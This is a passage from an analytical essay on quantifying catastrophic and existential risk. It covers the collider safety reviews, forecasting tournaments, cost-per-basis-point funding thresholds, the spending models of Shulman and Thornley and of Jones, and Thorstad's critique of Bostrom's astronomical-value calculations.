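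This is a good case, even though CERN paid the authors. Almost anyone able to check it is a physicist with some interest in colliders. The conflict of interest matters more for judgements that physics cannot settle, such as what counts as a comfortable margin. Kent wanted institutions to agree on acceptable bounds before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. He also recommended that one team argue for safety and another look for flaws, and he wrote *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* as a contribution to the search for flaws.

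CERN's physicists did not publish a probability of a black-hole disaster. But one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 at a Future of Humanity Institute conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

### The argument may be wrong

Nobody should be as confident as 10^-40 about anything that depends on a long argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety review gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

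P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The review supplies P(X|A), but the public needs to know P(X).

Suppose a review puts the risk at 1 in a billion, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 100,000 if it is. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/100,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11 in a billion

This is eleven times the stated figure, and ten of the eleven parts come from the possibility of a mistake. If the reviewers worked harder on the same argument and lowered their figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 10 in a billion. A second, independent argument would help more, which is why Ord and colleagues praised the CERN physicists for combining several.

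The chance of an error in such an analysis may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospitals get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Dar and colleagues' analysis of RHIC takes about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

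The mistake may be in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The model was wrong for the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that led to the founding of Pugwash. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

The collider argument also had a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. It ignored the anthropic shadow, which makes our planet's survival poor evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with evidence about when planets form, and put the risk from colliders below 1 in a trillion per year.

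The flaw was real, but the corrected bound was even lower than the original. String theorists also undermined Wilczek's argument that colliders could not make black holes by finding ways they might, but again other arguments for safety held. These cases suggest that P(X|not A) can be very small, because a bad argument often has a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues were less willing to assume this. They calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure. That seems too pessimistic about black holes, for which there was no positive evidence. But two harmless mistakes are weak evidence that such mistakes are usually harmless, especially since nobody would have survived to report a harmful one.

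The formula makes a big difference only when the stated risk is tiny. If a strong argument gave a 10% risk, a small chance of error might raise it only to 10.001%. Most estimates for AI, nuclear war and pandemics are far above one in a billion. Their weakness is that no rigorous argument supports them.

### Other ways to get a number

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of extreme hazard. They informally rated ten methods on four criteria. The table gives most of their ratings.

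| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
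| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation from experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known philosophical method is the doomsday argument. If you are equally likely to be any of the humans who will ever live, you are unlikely to be among the first 5%, so future people probably won't vastly outnumber those born so far. Estimates from different versions range from a 20% chance of human extinction within a century to less than a 2.5% chance within 5,100 years.

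Simple models break an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before, and multiply their probabilities. Lipsitch and Inglesby did this for the bird flu experiments, combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance of its spreading outside. Fouchier used the same model and got an estimate less than one ten-millionth as large. The arithmetic was easy to follow, but the researchers still had to judge which past accidents were relevant to Fouchier's laboratory.

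Near misses add information when an event is rare. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size, with a 0.4% chance each year that one hits the Earth. There is about a 67% chance that none will hit in a century, and if none did, someone who counted only impacts would underestimate the danger. Counting asteroids that passed close by would give a better estimate. This works less well for nuclear war. The false alarm caused by geese shows how a war might start by mistake, but it also shows that somebody caught the mistake.

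Of the sources in the review, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data or a model, including every source on AI. Beard and colleagues object to how casually researchers collect opinion, rather than to opinion itself. They wanted more use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Some researchers have since used it to study AI risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes one such study, which ran for three rounds in late 2025.

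Careful questioning can help experts give useful answers. In 2018 David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. They disputed that it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why not, and then what such a disease would have to be like. After that, most of them gave useful answers that agreed reasonably well. They still refused to let him quote them, because they thought it would harm their reputations.

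In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum replied to the review. He pointed out that most of the 67 estimates gave the probability of an event such as a nuclear war or an eruption, but not the probability that it would be severe enough to end civilisation. Estimating that second probability requires research on what happens afterwards, such as whether the survivors could grow food. He also noted that the better methods in the table are harder to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this in *Existential Risk Assessment*, but thought the field could easily improve on both counts because so many estimates failed to do even the simple things well.

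### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious attempt to improve on ordinary surveys was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other relevant subjects. The others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead.

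Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but nobody would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that accuracy takes too long to check in this field and that good substitutes are hard to find. The organisers therefore tried paying bonuses for explanations that persuaded others and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They reasoned that people who understand both sides of an argument may be more reliable, although this has not been shown for forecasts of the distant future.

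The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports on a tournament in which the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI. IDM's article quotes the tournament's figure for extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent", but that was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

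The two groups discussed the risks for four months but hardly changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already thought, especially about dates too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

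The specialists' median is not a reliable guide to the views of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. Some participants blamed the lack of agreement on the format, in which they exchanged written comments with anonymous strangers and often waited more than a week for a reply.

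In a separate survey of the public, people who gave the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, while those who gave it as "1 in" some number had a median of about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect specialists and superforecasters much less, because they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a thousandth of the effect would be larger than the gap between specialists and superforecasters.

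#### Who was right in the short run?

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups had overestimated progress in hydrogen and carbon capture.

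Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining opinions. But individuals did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

People's accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with their views on the risks up to 2100. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI are a reason to put less trust in their low estimates of its dangers. But someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. We may learn more in 2030, when the next batch of questions can be settled.

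The superforecasters do seem to have adjusted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from the spring of 2026 of when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median expert gave even odds of 2030 or earlier. When the survey began, AI could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate. METR reported in November that the length of task AI can manage was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that also applies at 80% success, AI will pass eight hours in early 2027, so even the superforecasters' date may have been too late.

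### Could anyone detect a one-in-a-million change?

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by five percentage points, which is 50,000 times the one-in-a-million reduction Rees hoped CSER would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* repeatedly surveys a panel on similar questions. Such a panel can show that opinion has moved, but no plausible survey could distinguish a change of one in a million from the effects of wording, rounding and people dropping out.

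Observing the world wouldn't help either. Suppose the risk of catastrophe this century is 10% without the group and one in a million lower, or 9.9999%, with it. To detect the difference by counting catastrophes, we would need to watch about 720 billion worlds with the group and 720 billion without it, each for a century. Each set of worlds would have about 72 billion catastrophes, and the expected difference between them would be 720,000, which is only twice what chance alone would typically produce.

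We can observe the outcome in only one world. If someone thinks it equally likely that the group achieved its reduction or achieved nothing, a century without catastrophe should raise their confidence that it achieved the reduction from 50% to about 50.00003%. A catastrophe would be almost as uninformative, because it was nearly as likely either way.

The claim can still have meaning if probability means reasonable confidence, as it does for Bostrom. To be consistent, someone who accepts particular figures for the size of a hazard, the effect of a remedy and the group's influence on whether governments adopt it must also accept the reduction in risk that those figures imply, however small. Each of the three figures is open to argument, and evidence can bear on some of them. Investigators cannot measure how probable a global catastrophe was, but they can, for example, ask officials what changed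 their minds.

A small reduction in risk can be meaningful even when people disagree about the total risk. Imagine that a measure would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk at 6% should think the measure reduces it by six in a million, and someone who puts it at 1% should think the reduction is one in a million. Their estimates of the total risk differ by 50,000 times the smaller reduction, but their estimates of the reduction differ only by a factor of six, and both should want the measure if it is cheap and harmless. Baum argues that a number matters only if it could change a decision. An action with no drawbacks is worth taking at any level of risk. When there are drawbacks, people have to decide with the rough probabilities they have, since doing nothing is also a choice, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues.

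A belief in a tiny reduction is still fragile, because the formula from Ord and colleagues applies to it too. If there is a 1% chance that the group has misunderstood the problem, and its work would then raise the risk by 1 in 10,000, the expected increase in risk is one in a million, which would cancel the whole benefit.

Experts can also easily produce such a number without any calculation. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly less. Kent could find no analysis that would have given Compton this figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question at Los Alamos. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up, and thought it was far too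 large.

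## What is a one-in-a-million reduction in risk worth?

A one-in-a-million reduction in risk can have a price even though nobody could detect it, just as insurance against a rare accident does. Rees (2014), in *The world in 2050 and beyond*, multiplied probability by consequences, as an insurer would, and concluded that it was worth spending a billion dollars a year to reduce the risk from asteroids. He expected a body a few kilometres across to hit the Earth about once in ten million years. If it killed all 7.2 billion people then alive, the toll would average 720 deaths a year, and a billion dollars a year would come to $1.4 million per life.

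In the same lecture he put the yearly risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War at about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids. By his method, lowering that risk would have been worth roughly $10 trillion a year, a tenth of what the world now produces. Multiplying the premium in proportion to the risk works when the premium is small but fails when it is very large, because people can't pay an insurer more than they earn.

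### What Rees left open

Rees told Scientific American that the stakes were so high that CSER would have justified its existence if it could "reduce the probability of catastrophe by one part in a million". This leaves open whether he meant an absolute or a relative reduction, what period he had in mind, and how many people would have to die for an event to count as a catastrophe.

In 2020 he set a different standard, telling the physicist Sean Carroll on Carroll's podcast that the centre would justify itself by cutting the probability of "any of these things by one part in a thousand". The two remarks agree if he meant a relative reduction the second time and the hazard had a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening (Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* of the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century), because a thousandth of a thousandth is one in a million. More probably, he chose round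 numbers to make a point and didn't calculate either one.

Rees told Carroll that the death of everyone would be much worse than the death of 90% of people, but that he finds it very hard to imagine anything that would kill everyone. So what he counts as a catastrophe presumably includes disasters that leave many survivors, and preventing one of those would save fewer lives than preventing extinction.

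The period matters because a group that lowers the risk by one in a million every year for a century achieves about a hundred times as much as one that does so once. The period also affects who benefits. Most people alive today will die of something else before 2126, so a catastrophe late in the century would mainly kill people not yet born.

### The value to people alive today

In the simplest case, the chance that everyone dies soon falls by one in a million in absolute terms, which saves an expected 8,200 of the 8.2 billion people now alive.

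Two prices per life are commonly used. The most efficient health charities can prevent a death for roughly $5,000, mostly by protecting young children from diseases such as malaria. At that price, 8,200 lives are worth $41 million. American regulators set the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, which makes the same lives worth $82 billion.

The larger price is 2,000 times the smaller one because the two measure different things. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the larger price measures how much they value their own safety. The smaller price, $5,000, is how little a donor can pay to save a life elsewhere. It doesn't measure what the child would be willing or able to pay.

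The table shows how much depends on the questions Rees left open.

| What a one-in-a-million reduction means | Expected lives saved | Value at $5,000 per life | Value at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, everyone would die | 8,200 | $41 million | $82 billion |
| Absolute, 5 billion would die | 5,000 | $25 million | $50 billion |
| Absolute, a tenth of humanity would die | 820 | $4.1 million | $8.2 billion |
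| Relative, from a 10% risk that everyone dies | 820 | $4.1 million | $8.2 billion |
| Relative, from a 10% risk that a tenth of humanity dies | 82 | $410,000 | $820 million |

The right-hand column is too high for the world as a whole. World output is about $12,000 per person, compared with $86,000 in the United States. If people everywhere would give up the same share of their income for safety, the average value of a statistical life would be about $1.4 million, and the $82 billion would fall to about $12 billion. An American government that counted only its own citizens would value the reduction at about $3.3 billion, for 330 lives.

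### Would that pay for a centre?

By June 2022 CSER had received over $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, but that was one of many gifts. The Leverhulme Centre's funding of £10 million (roughly $13 million) over ten years is a better guide to what this kind of research costs.

If a government valued each life at $10 million, the reduction in risk would be worth more than sixty times the $13 million cost, even on the least favourable reading in the table.

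A donor who could give to a malaria charity instead has a harder decision. At $5,000 per life, a $13 million centre does $41 million of good if Rees meant an absolute reduction in the risk of extinction, but only $4.1 million if he meant a relative reduction from 10%. In the second case, the donor would do more good by giving to the malaria charity. The centre breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in three million, which is about a third of the reduction that the absolute version of Rees's standard requires.

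This comparison counts only deaths, and treats a life saved from catastrophe as equal to a life saved from malaria, although the average person has fewer years left than a small child. Counting years of life instead would favour bednets somewhat, but this matters much less than whether the reduction in risk is absolute or relative.

### Prices per basis point

Some donors have already decided to spend their money on existential risk, so they need to know whether another project would reduce that risk more cheaply, not what the money could have done if spent on bednets. These donors usually state prices per basis point, which is a hundred times Rees's one in a million.

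The forecaster NunoSempere (2026) proposes an ambitious target of $5.4 million per basis point of risk reduction in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, or $54,000 for a reduction of one in a million. The post came out in July 2026, but most of the work is several years old.

The target is the money available divided by the risk to be removed. NunoSempere estimated that donors had between $3 billion and $15 billion for existential risk, and that the risk over roughly the next century was between 7% and 30%. Spending all the money and reducing the risk to zero would be a good outcome. At the midpoints of both ranges, that means removing 1,850 basis points of risk with $9 billion, or about $4.9 million per basis point. The $5.4 million figure is the average over the whole spread of possibilities.

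So the figure is not evidence of what it costs to lower a risk. If a new billionaire doubled the available money, the target price would double too, even though no project had become better or worse. The figure is useful mainly as a warning that the existing money will not lower risk much unless donors find very cheap reductions.

NunoSempere also estimated what AI safety research has cost so far per basis point of risk reduction, by guessing the size of the field, its pay and how much it has lowered the risk. The estimates ranged from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion, with a median of about $27 million. The high end is about 700 times the low end, mostly because the guesses for the total reduction ranged from 0.01% to 2%.

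The price at the other extreme is $20 billion per basis point, or $200 million for a one-in-a-million reduction. NunoSempere attributes it to Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher there, said in an interview that the foundation had valued saving the world at $200 trillion. The foundation seems to have used that number to find out whether work on existential risk could beat work on global health. It is about $24,000 per person now alive, nearly five times the cost of saving a life from malaria, so the foundation must also have given some weight to future generations.

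NunoSempere's own ceiling is lower, at about $3 billion per basis point. It is based on an imagined, much larger Manhattan Project, in which 10 to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to reduce a risk from 100% to zero. A project that costs more than this per basis point could not solve the problem even if all of humanity joined in.

The last column of the table shows what a $13 million centre would have to achieve to meet each price.

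| Price | Per basis point | Per one in a million | Absolute reduction needed from a $13 million centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's ambitious target | $5.4 million | $54,000 | 240 in a million |
| NunoSempere's median for AI safety research | $27 million | $270,000 | 48 in a million |
| NunoSempere's ceiling | $3 billion | $30 million | 0.4 in a million |
| Bednets, counting people now alive | $4.1 billion | $41 million | 0.3 in a million |
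| Figure attributed to Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | $200 million | 0.07 in a million |

A centre that reduced the risk by exactly one in a million would be comfortably more cost-effective than bednets. It would still be a poor choice for a donor who could fund AI safety research at NunoSempere's median price, because the same $13 million would then buy 48 times as much risk reduction.

NunoSempere uses headphones to explain the difference. A good pair might be worth $6,000 to someone who works better with them on, but paying that much would be silly when excellent pairs cost less than $500. Similarly, $41 million is the most a donor should pay for a one-in-a-million reduction when the alternative is bednets. If NunoSempere is right about what better projects cost, a donor who regularly paid that much would run out of money with many of those projects still unfunded.

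These conversions are easy to get wrong. NunoSempere quotes an example from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which $8–20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, and converts it to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the price should be $133–333 million per basis point, about eighty times as much.

### Shulman and Thornley's case for public spending

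Governments can afford risk reductions that no charity could, and they already have a method for deciding how much to spend on safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to global catastrophes. They argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing them, even if it counts only the benefits to Americans alive today.

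By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, then

risk per century = 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

A 17% risk over a century, if constant, is about 1.85% per decade. The world's population will stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion would kill at least five people in nine. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

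The nuclear part is debatable because it assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Research teams disagree about the smoke from such a war, and Shulman expects a less severe nuclear winter than some of them do. On the other hand, the 3% for pandemics leaves out pandemics that would kill 5 billion people without being existential catastrophes.

They then list measures for the government to fund over ten years.

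| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity plans from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, including protective equipment and prototype vaccines | $176.4 billion |
| A national network to check rivers and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert | Up to $10 billion |
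| AI safety research and work on AI governance | Up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round this up to "less than $400 billion" and expect the whole package to lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, a thousand times Rees's one in a million. They value the benefit as follows:

1. A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's chance of dying by at least 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
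2. The Department of Transportation's lowest value of a statistical life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Governments count future benefits for less than present ones. Shulman and Thornley use 7% a year, the highest rate in official guidance, and assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. This leaves $646 billion.

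The benefit is therefore more than one and a half times the cost. Americans already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved. The benefit to them alone, $517 billion, is enough to justify the spending, so the argument doesn't depend on caring about future generations or people in other countries.

Most of these assumptions are cautious. The benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost, with the department's main value of $11.8 million, a discount rate of 3% and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider a better estimate.

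The calculation is less cautious in how it values years of life. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the $400 billion cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often quote, it would be worth about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s and has no principled basis, and that many of the individual measures would be worth their cost even at that value.

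#### What carries the result

The three steps above don't use the 17% estimate. The result depends on the 0.1-point reduction, and the estimates of total risk matter only because they make that reduction seem modest, at about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.13% per decade, and few people would expect $400 billion to remove three-quarters of that. Their 9% estimate for the death of a tenth of humanity is about 1.2% per decade. Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths lies between these two outcomes.

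They offer little support for the 0.1-point reduction. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds like ours that differ in everything we are uncertain about, and say the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. This explains what the claim means but gives no evidence for it. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail the test on their cautious assumptions.

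Treating the measures as one package also hides a mismatch between spending and risk. About 94% of the money goes on biology, which accounts for 3 of Ord's 18 points of risk, while AI accounts for 10 points and gets 3% of the money. To deliver 0.1 points alone, the biological measures would have to remove about a third of the decade's risk from engineered pandemics. AI research would have to remove only about a tenth of the decade's risk from AI, at a thirtieth of the price. A government that funded the biology but dropped the AI research might lose most of the benefit while saving only 3% of the money.

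Shulman and Thornley's separate argument for the biological measures is the most solid part of their case because it relies on something that has happened. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, the yearly risk is 1%, and cutting it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. That is only slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year the measures cost, but it doesn't include the benefit of preventing anything worse than Covid.

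The package is expensive compared with the prices donors use. It costs $40 billion per basis point of risk reduction, or $400 million per one-in-a-million reduction. Counting everyone in the world, the package would save 5 million lives in expectation at $80,000 each, sixteen times the cost of saving a life from malaria. That is still excellent value for a government that regularly spends millions of dollars to save one of its own citizens.

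The discount rate matters little over ten years but a great deal over a hundred. At 7% a year, a benefit that arrives in a century counts for less than an 800th of its face value, so the $82 billion that Rees's reduction is worth at American prices would fall to about $95 million.

### Jones's model of spending on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches much larger sums for AI alone, also without counting future generations. He notes that Americans in effect gave up about 4% of a year's gross domestic product (GDP) to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

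How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In the model, people choose what share *s* of their income to give up before a single moment of danger, and the best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

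The full model assumes that each extra dollar achieves less than the last, rather than the same amount. In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best level of spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the share to 8.3%. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%.

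Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money could do little about it, but in 65% it was at least 1% of GDP. One percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones kept the conclusion about 1% of GDP when the paper appeared as a book chapter.

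#### A problem with the baseline

The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the inputs in the March 2025 version of the paper. With those inputs, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.45 years, less than half of what people would pay for it. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, would each buy only about 62 cents' worth of safety.

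The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the equations, which count the protection from ten years of spending but subtract only one year of lost consumption. If the cost counts in all ten years, the best share is zero in the baseline and in most of the simulations. The simple formula has the same problem, and correcting it lowers its 1.8% to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

This weakens Jones's numbers more than his general argument. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending in the corrected model is above zero once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, it is about 8% of GDP a year. A reader who accepts that answer can therefore keep something like Jones's original average. To justify spending at a risk of 1%, a reader has to believe that it reduces the risk more effectively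 than Jones assumed.

The cost of reducing the risk affects how much spending is justified far more than the value placed on a life, which varies among regulators only from about $7 million to $16.5 million. In Jones's baseline, the first 0.1 percentage points of risk reduction cost about $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect their whole package to achieve as much for under $400 billion, with only $10 billion of it going to AI. Even a 1% risk from AI would justify a large programme at their price, but none at Jones's. Neither figure comes from data. Shulman and Thornley judged theirs to be a low bar, and Jones took roughly the middle of a range from useless to almost completely effective.

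## When does multiplying tiny probabilities by huge stakes mislead?

Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, argued for large budgets without relying on the value of future generations. Counting those generations makes almost any reduction in risk, however small, seem better than anything else a donor could do.

### Bostrom's calculation

In 2013 Bostrom supposed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and could support at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. An existential catastrophe would prevent all of them, so lowering its probability by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is worth

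10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

or a hundred million. Rees's one in a million is a hundred times larger. On Bostrom's figures it would be worth 10 billion lives, compared with 8,200 if we count only people alive today.

Bostrom considered this estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gave him 10^52 lives. He wrote that even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His inputs actually give 10^30 lives. The mistake, a factor of ten billion, doesn't change his conclusion, which is a reason to be wary of arguments with numbers this large.

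He concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should usually try to maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, though he offered this only as a rule of thumb.

### Ten million centuries of low risk

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives matter as much as present ones and that adding happy people makes the world better. His three objections are to the assumptions about the future in calculations like Bostrom's.

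The first is that Bostrom's 10^-8 is a change in cumulative risk over ten million centuries. If the risk per century is a constant *r*, humanity has a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long when

(1 − *r*)^10,000,000 = 10^-8

which gives *r* ≈ 1.84 in a million. (Thorstad's 2023 working paper prints 1.6.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. So a change that sounds tiny may require an enormous fall in the risk per century, and every later generation would have to keep the risk that low.

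Ord replied, in a comment on Thorstad's paper, that the project Bostrom was valuing only has to get humanity past a danger today. It doesn't have to make the distant future safe, provided there is some chance that the risk later falls for other reasons. He thought a 1 in a million chance would be enough for Bostrom's argument, and his own guess was much higher. He pointed out that the nautilus, a relative of the squid, has been around for 500 million years.

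Dan Keys gave an example in a comment on a blog version by Thorstad. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving the next billion. Raising the first figure from 1% to 1.01% would then raise the overall chance of survival by 10^-8. That increase of 0.01 percentage points is a lot for one research centre to achieve, but not absurd for humanity.

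Ord and Keys are right that people today don't have to lower the risk in every later century themselves. But if Bostrom's billion safe years have only a 1 in a million chance of happening, his hundred million lives fall to a hundred, and Rees's reduction is worth 10,000 future lives, about as many as the 8,200 present ones. Lasting safety has to be a good deal more likely than that for the result to be astronomical if people never leave Earth.

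### Other dangers still to come

Thorstad's second objection is that calculations of this kind ignore background risk, meaning the danger from everything the project doesn't address. His main example is a paper on engineered diseases and biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the cost of saving a year of life by making human extinction from such causes less likely:

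cost per life-year = *C* ÷ (*N* × *L* × *R*)

*C* is $250 billion, their rough estimate of the cost of keeping the world's health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. *N* is the expected number of extinctions from biological causes in a century. *L* is 10^16, the years of life at stake if Earth would otherwise support 10 billion people at a time for about a million years. *R* is the share of the risk that the money removes, which they assumed to be only 1% because anyone trying to cause extinction would probably design the disease to defeat medical defences.

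They estimated *N* in three ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. For another, they took published estimates of how often research on dangerous viruses might start a pandemic, and assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity. The third used the fact that wars and terrorist attacks become rarer in a fairly regular way as the death toll rises. They extended this pattern to events that kill more than 5 billion people and assumed that a tenth of those involving biological weapons would lead to extinction. The lowest figure from the third method is 50 in a million per century, so

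$250 billion ÷ (0.00005 × 10^16 × 0.01) = $50 per life-year

This assumes that if humanity escapes the disease, it will last the full million years. Thorstad instead assumes a constant total risk *r* in each century, of which *b* is biological. Removing 1% of *b* in this century alone then adds

10^12 × 0.01*b* ÷ *r* life-years

The 10^12 is the number of life-years that 10 billion people live in a century. Dividing by *r* multiplies this by the average number of centuries gained by surviving this one, which is five if *r* is 20%. If *b* is 0.00005, the gain is 2.5 million life-years, and each one costs $100,000 instead of $50.

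Thorstad also has a formula for spending that removes 1% of the biological risk in every future century:

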